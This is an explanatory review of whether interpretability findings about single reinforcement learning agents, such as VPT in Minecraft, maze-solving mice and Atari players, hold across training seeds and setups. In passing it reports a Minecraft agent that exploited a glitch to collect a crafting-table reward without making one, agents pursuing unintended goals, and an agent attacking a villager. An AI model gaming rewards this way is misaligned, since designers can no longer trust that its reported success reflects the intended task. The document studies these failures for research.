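# Do interpretability findings about one trained reinforcement learning agent hold for other training runs?

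## What one trained agent can and cannot show

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In most current systems the agent is a neural network, and nobody can tell why it acts as it does just by reading its millions of numerical weights. Interpretability researchers try to explain its behaviour, usually by studying one network at a time. One method, circuit analysis, traces the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most circuit analysis looks at a single model, and often at a single checkpoint, meaning the weights saved at one moment of training. The results may not hold for another network trained in the same way from a different random start.

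VPT (Video PreTraining), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is a good example of the problem because Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) raised it themselves in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. They trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online gameplay video, then trained it further on videos of the first few minutes of a game, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The finished agent makes the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Proficient human players usually need more than 20 minutes.

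*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined the resulting network. VPT's memory reaches back only 128 frames, about six seconds, although a successful attempt lasts three to ten minutes. The paper found that the network puts most of its attention on the last three or four frames and on a few older "key-frames", such as the moment a block breaks. It suggested that the key-frames let the agent recognise which step of the task it has reached, but called this idea speculative. It also reported a failure in which the agent punched a villager to death. This happened in roughly 30% of episodes when the researchers stood a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves, with invisible blocks to stop it walking off. Killing a villager takes around 20 punches, so stray clicks can't explain the deaths.

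"We are like a behavioral biology lab with a single rat," they wrote of their own work. They did not know whether any of the analysis would transfer beyond the one checkpoint, and they thought it likely that retraining VPT from other initial weights could produce agents that react differently to the villager. In the original project, Baker and colleagues ran each training only once because of the cost, so there are no sibling agents for comparison. They reasoned that deep learning results tend to vary little between training runs. Even if that is true of scores, two agents with similar scores can still treat a villager under leaves differently.

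### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training searches for a policy with a high expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives early rewards more weight than late ones. The main families of algorithms differ in what the network learns to output.

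Value-based methods train the network to predict. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs, for every action $a$ available in state $s$, an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward to come if the agent takes that action and plays optimally afterwards. The policy is then to take the action with the highest estimate. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure. The agent keeps its most recent experience, typically a million transitions from one state to the next, in a replay buffer. The algorithm draws random minibatches from the buffer and changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

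$$\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2,$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which the algorithm refreshes from time to time. To try out unfamiliar actions, the agent acts at random with some probability, which in their main experiments falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

Policy-gradient methods train the network to output action probabilities. After a stretch of play, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. The expectation is a separate estimate of the state's value. A2C (advantage actor-critic) takes one update step on each batch of play and then discards the batch. PPO (proximal policy optimization) takes several steps on the same batch and, as Baker and colleagues explain, clips the loss so that the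 policy cannot change too much at once. The last stage of VPT's training used an algorithm derived from PPO.

Two differences matter when comparing a DQN with a PPO or A2C agent. The DQN learns from a mixture of its older and newer behaviour, while a PPO or A2C agent learns only from its most recent behaviour. The DQN also outputs predicted reward rather than action probabilities, so an analysis of "what influences the output" does not measure quite the same thing in both.

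### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. For DQN, these choices include the initial weights, the exploratory actions, the minibatches and any chance events in the environment. To measure how much each matters, Nagarajan and colleagues trained groups of five agents on the Atari game Breakout, varying one source of randomness per group. When they fixed every source, all five runs were identical. The standard deviation of the final scores was 44% of their mean when only the initial weights differed, 17% when only the exploratory actions differed and 7% when only the minibatches differed.

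Five runs per group are too few to rank these sources. Even in a group where every seed was the same and only rounding differences in the graphics processor's arithmetic remained, the final scores had a standard deviation of 12% of the mean. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a "cascading effect", in which a tiny difference in the weights eventually changes an action, the changed action leads to different states, and those states become the data for the next update.

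In reinforcement learning, unlike most other machine learning, the agent's own actions select its training data. Retraining a game-playing agent with a new seed therefore changes the games it learns from as well as its initial weights, which can make two runs of the same setup diverge. An image classifier retrained with a new seed typically sees the same images in a different order.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two influences. They trained pairs of DQN-type agents from different initial weights on identical batches in identical order, but let only one agent in each pair choose the actions. The other, passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. Even with identical data, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average across 57 Atari games. When the passive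 agent drew half of its training data from its own play, the gap in score disappeared. The 75% figure is not an estimate for two ordinary runs, because a passive agent is artificial and usually plays poorly. But the experiment does show how much learning depends on an agent experiencing the results of its own choices.

The initial weights don't determine the outcome either. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) compared continuous-control runs that had the same initial weights and earliest experience but independent randomness after that. The runs' scores barely correlated.

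A training setup (the environment, reward, algorithm, architecture and hyperparameters that stay fixed between runs) therefore produces a whole distribution of policies, its policy class. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the members of such a class differ. They trained ten agents with each of eight algorithms on three Atari games, sampled 30 states from each game, and altered those states in dozens of ways, for example by removing a shield in Space Invaders. Their measure of agreement in a given state is

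$$R = 1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{\log_2 N},$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the action distributions of the $N$ agents lie apart. It equals 1 when all the agents act alike. High scores did not guarantee agreement. After ten million frames of Space Invaders, DQN agents played competently and differed a good deal, while agents trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, played well and acted alike. Some barely trained groups also agreed closely, because every agent in them repeated one default action.

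### Five kinds of finding

How far a result might generalize to other training runs depends partly on the kind of result. The VPT study includes five kinds.

| Kind of finding | Usual method | Example from VPT |
|---|---|---|
| Which cue drives behaviour | Changing the scene and watching the actions | A villager in place of a trunk, under leaves, draws an attack as a tree does |
| What the agent attends to | Attention weights, or saliency maps (pictures of how much each part of the input influenced the output) | The last three or four frames and some key-frames |
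| What its activations encode | Probes (simple models trained to read a quantity from the activations), or pictures of a layer's response | The fifth convolutional layer shows no clear boundary between villager and tree |
| Which internal mechanism causes an action | Switching parts of the network off, or altering their activity | Adding the activity for "tree" minus that for "empty field" makes the agent punch thin air |
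| Which inputs make it fail | Building or searching for harmful situations | The agent kills the villager in roughly 30% of episodes |

Finding a regular pattern in an agent is poor evidence of what causes its behavior. Jucys and colleagues set 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, on a recorded episode, and could shift the probability of an attack only at moments when the agent was already unsure. They also cite earlier work on attention head 0.9, in the network's first attention layer. Disabling this head changed the network's preference for attacking without hurting its performance on the task. An attention head can therefore produce a real, regular pattern without being necessary for the task. Similarly, the villager kill rate counts failures but doesn't identify which property of the scene triggers the attack. To find out, someone would have to vary the brown clothes, the leaves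 and the stillness separately.

### Four targets of generalisation

A finding also needs a stated scope. The narrowest claim is that it holds for the same checkpoint on new inputs. Even this can take a lot of testing, because agents such as VPT sample their actions at random. Jucys and colleagues once gave VPT enough logs to make a crafting table, but it picked up the logs in its inventory, dropped them and went to chop trees. The researchers had to run over 500 more episodes to see this behavior again.

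Running more episodes can settle questions about one checkpoint, but even ten thousand episodes add no evidence about other seeds, because they all sample the same trained policy. Testing whether a finding holds across seeds requires retraining the agent, and the number of runs needed depends on the claim. A result could hold for every PPO seed and still fail for DQN, so a claim about other algorithms requires agents trained with, for example, both algorithms in the same environment. A claim about other environments requires agents trained on a different game or task.

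Evidence from a related agent or a different training setup can be mistaken for evidence about other runs of the same setup. Jucys and colleagues briefly tried STEVE-1, a Minecraft agent that follows written instructions, and found that it went to demolish a village house when told to chop trees. STEVE-1's developers built it on VPT, so this result is not a replication in an independent run. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case where the starting model differed. Reinforcement learning from VPT's general starting model produced an agent that exploited a glitch to collect the reward for a crafting table without making a usable one. The behaviour did not appear when training started from the model specialised in the early game. These are different training setups, so running more seeds of one would not have revealed what the other does.

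Studying one agent is enough to establish that a setup *can* produce a certain behaviour. It is also the right approach if people are going to use that particular checkpoint. But it cannot show prevalence, the share of a setup's runs in which the finding holds. Jucys and colleagues claimed only to have shown that existing tools yield insights into a complex agent, and to have supplied ideas to test on others. Biderman and colleagues point out that comparing seeds also has a drawback, because it treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise. If a robot has a dangerous habit, that peculiarity may be what its owner most needs to understand.

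### When two mechanisms count as the same

Counting the runs in which a mechanism recurs requires a criterion for recurrence. There is no reason to expect a retrained VPT to have a counterpart of head 0.9 in the same slot, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which mechanisms in two language models can correspond:

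- functional: the components do the same job, wherever they sit;
- positional: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth;
- developmental: they emerge at the same stage of training;
- relational: they connect to other components in the same way, for example by directly following a certain kind of head;
- configurational: they occupy a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

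Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. The other four add detail and, where they hold, confidence.

He tested two of them on a very simple component, the attention head that looks at the immediately preceding word or word-fragment (token). He used nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and computed every head's average attention from each token to the one before it at 16 checkpoints during training. The timing was consistent. In all four sizes, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, and the growth curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The position varied more, and in the smallest model the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports the same pattern for a more complex ability, the use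 of context to settle the meaning of ambiguous words. The ability developed similarly across seeds of the smallest Pythia, but the layer that held the key heads varied.

Trott measured where attention heads attend, but did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. He also chose a case he considered close to the easiest possible. Reinforcement learning is likely harder, because an agent's seed changes its training data, whereas the Pythia runs all used the same training text.

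Other work on language models is more encouraging. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a fitted linear map to transfer probes and directions in activation space from one model to others. These tools kept much of their effect, and nearly all of it when the data used to fit the map included the kind of prompt the tool deals with. Fitting the map requires the second model's activations, so the method helps researchers reuse a finding in a model they already have, but it does not predict what a model will contain before it is trained.

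An obvious objection to Trott's project is that automation will make it unnecessary. If software can quickly find the circuits in any new network, researchers can analyse each one afresh instead of extrapolating. Jucys and colleagues similarly wrote that, if mechanisms change unpredictably during training, developers will need tools that run automatically after every significant update. Trott replies that a theory of generalisability explains what makes two models alike or different, which is worth knowing for its own sake, and that researchers with thousands of automated analyses would need the theory's vocabulary to make sense of them. This is a good answer for scientists, but a weaker one for a developer who only wants to know whether today's checkpoint is safe and could manage with fresh analysis alone, provided it is dependable.

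### The agent's seed and the tool's seed

Many interpretability tools involve random choices. A probe starts from random weights, and a control experiment may disable randomly chosen components. The analysis seed fixes these choices. It is separate from the seed used to train the agent, but changing either seed can produce similar differences in the results. If two agents appear to have different features (properties of the input that a network represents in its activations), the cause may be the agents or the tool. Repeating the analysis on one unchanged checkpoint with different analysis seeds shows how much the results vary because of the tool alone.

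The published measurements of this effect come from language models, and some show a large effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a control experiment that disabled randomly chosen attention heads in a billion-parameter Pythia model. The original analysis seed gave a result of 36%, against a baseline of 4%. Eight further seeds averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%. In another model of similar size, the original seed was typical.

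Sparse autoencoders raise the same difficulty. These auxiliary networks re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. In one large case, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that small changes to the data or settings can also yield very different circuits.

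According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur across seeds, while rare ones vary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the recurring features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features fall within regions of activation space that do recur, which suggests that different seeds often divide the same region differently.

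## Maze agents: does the agent follow colour or shape?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. They then put it in mazes where a yellow gem and a red diagonal line replaced the yellow line. The mouse went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes where the red line lay in its path. It seemed to have learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. Two other researchers later repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with more than 1,000 agents, so we can check whether this conclusion holds across training runs.

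The experiment was one of the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in an unfamiliar environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the far right, often missing the coin.

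*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to systems trained without reinforcement learning. It also added the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The mouse's choice of the gem counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designers meant the mouse to seek lines.

### A simpler maze and 100 agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent often could not see the red line in the original test. The software shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the network receives it. This erased the line completely in about half of the mazes, but erased the gem in only about 20%. The missing lines weaken the evidence that the agent preferred the gem's colour.

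They built a simpler version to remove this difference. The maze was always 5 × 5 squares and had no dead ends, the objects had pure colours, and an episode ended when the mouse reached either object. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained behaved like the original. According to the LessWrong version of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, this agent reached the yellow gem before the red line in 81% of test mazes and took four steps on average.

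Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, for 10 million steps each, changing only the seed. The seed determined the network's initial weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded two measures:

- **Preference** is the share of test mazes in which the agent reaches a given object before the other one.
- **Capability** is the mean length of an episode. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent that moves at random needs about 96.

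The preference measure needs a baseline, because an agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. In test mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that seeks only one of the two objects should therefore show a preference of at most about 80%, so the first agent's 81% was a full preference for the gem.

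Episode length is a rougher measure, because an agent that solves most mazes in four steps but gets stuck in the rest can have a mean of 200 steps. Ramanauskas and Şimşek observed that this rarely happened.

They tested the same 100 agents with lines of three colours:

| Choice in the test maze | Result across 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
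| Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, and others preferred the gem |
| Blue line or yellow gem | All preferred the gem, and some became less capable |

Many of these agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, so they were not simply looking for yellow. Agent-3016, named after its seed, preferred the green line, while Agent-3472 preferred the yellow gem. Both were fully capable and came from the same training setup.

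### Red, green and blue channels

The explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the intensity of red, green and blue at each point. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue, so the yellow line appeared in both the red and green channels during training. An agent could earn the same reward by using either channel or both to find the line.

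The choice of channel makes a difference only when the colours change. On a plain black background, a red line is invisible in the green channel, and a green line is invisible in the red one. If an agent relies on a single channel, its choices should be as follows:

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Blue line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both are visible, and the line looks just as it did in training, so it takes the line | Only the gem is visible, so it takes the gem | Only the gem is visible, so it takes the gem |
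| Green | Only the gem is visible, so it takes the gem | Both are visible, and the line looks just as it did in training, so it takes the line | Only the gem is visible, so it takes the gem |

An agent that relies on the green channel therefore appears to follow colour when the line is red and shape when the line is green, although it uses the same cue both times. An agent that uses both channels could go to either object, because the line has the right shape but shows up in only one of the two channels, while the gem has the wrong shape but shows up in both.

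This account predicts symmetrical results for the red and green lines, but in the first experiment many agents preferred the green line to the gem, while the red line attracted hardly any. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the difference came from the maze's nine background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three channels. The textures could have made the yellow line easier to detect in one channel than in another, so that few agents came to rely on red alone.

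To test this, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines looked much more alike. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference, though more agents lost capability. When the black-background agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. The colours still differed in that agents preferring the red line became somewhat less capable in this test, while those preferring the green line did not. The colours of the maze walls or of the mouse itself may be responsible.

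### What the choice of channel leaves unexplained

If an agent relies on green, it should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked whether the two preferences go together by fitting a linear regression to the results of the 100 black-background agents. The $R^2$ was 0.56, meaning that agents' choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship.

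Some of the remaining 44% of the variation may be unexplained because a straight line fits the relationship poorly, since preferences level off near 80%. The agents may also differ in ways other than their choice of channel. Chance in the testing can explain little of the 44%, because each preference comes from 1,000 mazes and so has a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points. The 56% may overstate the role of channels, because both tests include a red line, and anything else that made an agent avoid red lines would also strengthen the correlation.

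Agent-8894 is a clear exception. It preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. If it had relied only on green, it could not have detected the red line and should have gone to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it learned both cues, and that the line's shape influenced it more than the colour green.

The results of another experiment were harder to explain. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralisation, because only the red channel shows such a line. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. The choice of channel can't account for the split, because both objects are equally bright in the red channel.

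When tests paired the red line with a green or a blue one, the agents' preference for the red line rose above 80%. This suggests that they were steering around the other line and not just ignoring it, perhaps because they treated it as a wall. Some agents may have avoided a yellow line for the same reason, since yellow contains green. That would not explain Agent-1983, which was also trained on the red line but competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was green, although its training goal contained no blue.

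### Which conclusions survived retraining

In the textured maze, most of the 100 agents took the yellow gem over the red line, as originally observed. This confirms Langosco and colleagues' earlier report that their result was consistent across several seeds.

The general conclusion that such agents prefer colour to shape did not hold, because many of the same 100 agents chose a green line over a yellow gem. Showing that the behaviour varied took both many seeds and a new test object. If the 100 agents had been tested only with a red line, they would have seemed to confirm a preference for colour. Testing a single agent with a green line could also have misled, since Agent-3016 would have suggested that agents follow shape and Agent-3472 that they follow colour.

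The choice of channel explains both results, and the explanation applies to the whole class of policies the setup produces rather than to a single agent. Each run comes to rely on red, green or a mixture, and the background affects how common each outcome is. The original observation therefore holds only for a particular setup. On black backgrounds, where neither channel had such an advantage, the agents were more evenly divided.

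D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that perform equally well on data like the training data. Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate

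$$\beta-\frac{1}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two separate values. Many pairs of values fit the early data equally well, yet they can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on the value of $D$ it starts from. In the maze, similarly, the reward requires an agent to detect the yellow line but doesn't determine which channel it uses.

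D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in random seed. On the standard test, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered images.

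D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the training data makes unavoidable. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. A classifier trained on such photographs gets better results by relying on the ink, so every run should learn to rely on it. When a failure is due to underspecification, some runs may avoid it. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret because, as they note, changing the seed explores only some of the models that would fit the training data. The 100 agents that mostly chose the yellow gem therefore don't prove that the task itself favours yellow. The network, the algorithm or the background may have led them all to prefer it.

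The remedy is to add training data that separates the possible goals. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. For the mouse, this could mean including mazes with yellow gems that earn no reward. This remedy only works if the designer anticipates the ambiguity, and a person looking at a yellow line is unlikely to think of separate red and green channels.

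### 512 agents trained on a white line

Some agents behaved unlike any of the others, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran a larger experiment to look for rare cases. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White has the maximum value in the red, green and blue channels, so an agent could use any one or more of them. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. This gave 22 numbers per agent, a preference and a capability for each pair, which they searched using clustering and outlier-detection software and simple sorting.

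Several agents stood out:

- Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. It had a strong preference for purple lines.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they were trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.
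- Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both had a very strong preference for blue lines. Agent-1278 lost its competence when the maze contained only a red and a green line, but Agent-410 did not.
- Agent-9510 lost much of its capability when the maze contained two white lines.

The choice of channel explains some of these cases well. White and yellow differ only in blue, so an agent that ignores the blue channel can't tell them apart. An agent that relies on blue alone can't detect a red or a green line, which fits the failure of Agent-1278. Agent-410 must have had some other way to detect those lines.

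Agent-439's behaviour is harder to explain. Reliance on the blue channel would lead an agent to the white gem, because a yellow line is invisible in that channel. But Agent-1278 and Agent-410 seemed to rely heavily on blue, and neither combined a strong preference for the gem with high capability. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not examine the network's internal activity, so the cause of Agent-439's behaviour remains unknown.

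With 1,000 mazes per test, chance can't explain a strong preference like Agent-439's, but it can explain smaller effects. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, an inconsistent cycle that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute almost entirely to chance. Searching 22 measurements for each of 512 agents will also always turn up some results that look unusual. The list is good evidence that rare behaviours exist, but only a rough guide to how common each one is.

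These outliers matter because ordinary training would not reveal them. Agent-439 was competent, and its unusual preference appeared only in a test with a white gem and a yellow line. A study with five or ten runs would almost certainly have missed an agent this rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether the largest AI models might have similar peculiarities that depend on the seed, and point out that retraining such models hundreds of times to find out would be infeasible.

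### Colour and shape in other networks

Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn any meaningful general rule. They expect more complex agents that work from images to show a real preference between colour and shape. Photographs rarely contain pure red or yellow, so the choice of channel may matter less outside simple games. All their agents used the same algorithm, PPO, and the same type of network.

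Studies of image classifiers used more realistic pictures, although their results differ on how much the seed matters. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed a test from research on how children learn words. They showed a trained network an object, an item of the same shape and an item of the same colour, and recorded which of the two items it matched to the object. One network chose the shape match 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. This shape bias varied greatly between networks that differed only in their seed, even though they classified images almost equally well. It also rose and fell as a single network trained.

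Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, found much more agreement between networks. They trained classifiers on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct answer equally well, then tested them on drawings where the cues conflicted. Three types of network relied mainly on colour, consistently across ten sets of initial weights. Scimeca and colleagues propose that this happens because colour is a simpler cue, meaning that it takes less information to describe. Far more settings of a network's weights produce a classifier based on a simple cue than one based on a complex cue, so training is more likely to produce a classifier that uses a simple cue.

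This may also explain why the maze agents disagreed. On a black background, a yellow line is exactly as easy to detect in the red channel as in the green one, so small random differences can decide which channel an agent uses. If this explanation is right, the seed would matter most when several cues are about equally easy to learn, while most runs may settle on the same cue if it is much simpler than the others. Neither study tested this directly.

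The closest later experiment with maze agents is by Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They used 8 × 8 mazes and objects that combined three colours with four shapes. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, then retrained copies of them on a further object, producing another 96 agents. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

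On average, shape influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of the original result. But the balance depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The average result may not apply to other agents, since Brown and Young attribute it to the type of network they used, which is known to favour shape.

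Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their experiment does not show how much an agent's preferences would change if they retrained it. They argue that having many similar training setups partly makes up for this. For example, red and blue play equivalent roles in their mazes, and a model fitted to all of their agents gave the two colours nearly equal influence (4.5 for red and 4.8 for blue, compared with 8.9 for crosses). The similarity between red and blue is reassuring about the averages, but averages can hide differences between agents. In the experiment by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, agents showed no preference between a red and a green line on average, but many of them strongly preferred one or the other.

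The model's accuracy on individual agents is better evidence that the seed had a limited effect. Using only an agent's training history, the model identified the preferred object in 88% of the pairs where the agent had a clear preference. Its overall error was almost as low for agents it had not been fitted to. The model had no information about seeds, so it could not have been this accurate if the seed had largely determined what each agent preferred. The remaining errors could come from the seed or from flaws in the model, and only retraining the same agents with new seeds would separate the two.

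## Atari agents: does attention follow the seed or the algorithm?

The maze researchers worked out what each agent was looking for by watching where it went. Studies of Atari agents more often use saliency maps, which show the parts of the screen that influenced the network's output. Researchers usually call this influence the agent's "attention", although most of these networks have no attention mechanism. In these studies, agents that differ only in their seed attend to much the same objects, but changing the algorithm, the reward or even one hyperparameter can shift their attention elsewhere.

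### Three ways to make a saliency map

A gradient map shows how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in each pixel. If $f$ is the output and $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$, the saliency of that pixel is $|\partial f/\partial x_p|$. Gradients are quick to compute but can be hard to interpret. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) points out that these pixel changes may have no physical meaning in the game.

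Greydanus and colleagues blurred part of the screen instead. Their perturbation method takes a frame $I$, blurs a small region around position $(i,j)$ to get a new frame $I'$, and calculates

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\right\|^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain, so a large $S$ there means that the position mattered to the agent's choice. Repeating the calculation across the screen gives the map.

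Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself. In the version that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied to Atari agents, the pixels' relevance scores $R_p$ must add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(\mathbf{x}).$$

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and one of its two inputs contributed three times as much as the other, the inputs receive 6 and 2.

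The choice of method can change the conclusion. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six DQN agents on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong players dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball gets behind it and clears many bricks unaided. Relevance maps put more weight on the tunnel as training went on. Gradient maps of the same agents put no weight on the tunnel and peaked near the ball instead of on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that a gradient map highlights where moving the ball would change the prediction most. They would have missed the change of strategy if they had used only gradient maps.

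### From a map to an explanation

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to explain a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. This is plausible, but a map cannot confirm it. A direct test would be to change how the opponent moves and see whether the agent still wins.

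Claims based on saliency maps were rarely tested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 such claims about agents in 11 of the 90 papers they searched. Forty of these went beyond where the agent was "looking" and offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

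Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could edit the state of play:

- In Breakout, the map lit up around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When they moved the tunnel sideways, or mirrored the whole scene, the pattern did not move with it.
- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Replacing it with random numbers made the agent play worse, while a fixed score did much less harm. The saliency of the score stayed almost the same in both cases.
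- Enemies near the player in Amidar seemed to be more salient than distant ones. Measurements showed no substantial relationship, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

The study used a single A2C agent for each game, so other agents might have learned to aim at tunnels. But one counterexample is enough to support its main point, that saliency maps can suggest explanations but not establish them.

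### Agents that differ only in their seed

A map can be reproducible even if its meaning is uncertain. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained five PPO agents with different seeds on each of six Atari games. For each game, they made perturbation maps of the same 100 screens for all five agents and compared the maps between every pair of agents. The average correlation was 0.924, high enough that they used the average of the five maps for the rest of their analysis.

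Their standard error of 0.001 overstates the certainty of this figure because it treats 6,000 comparisons as independent when they all come from 30 agents. One odd agent would affect only 4 of the 60 pairs and could go unnoticed in the average. Some of the agreement may also not come from learning. Untrained networks already responded to conspicuous parts of the image, so their maps correlated slightly with where people look (0.17, rising to 0.32 after training).

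Guo and colleagues found that agents attended to different things when trained with a different discount factor, the hyperparameter that sets how much an agent values later rewards. In Breakout, agents with a discount factor of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball. At 0.9999 they attended to the number of lives left, which matters only in the long run, and at 0.99 they attended to both.

Network size also affected where relevance fell in Lapuschkin and colleagues' Breakout experiments. In their standard network, relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle and finally on the tunnel. In a smaller network, with one fully connected layer instead of two, relevance rose early on the ball and paddle but never shifted to the tunnel. The smaller network returned the ball only three times out of four.

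### The attention profile

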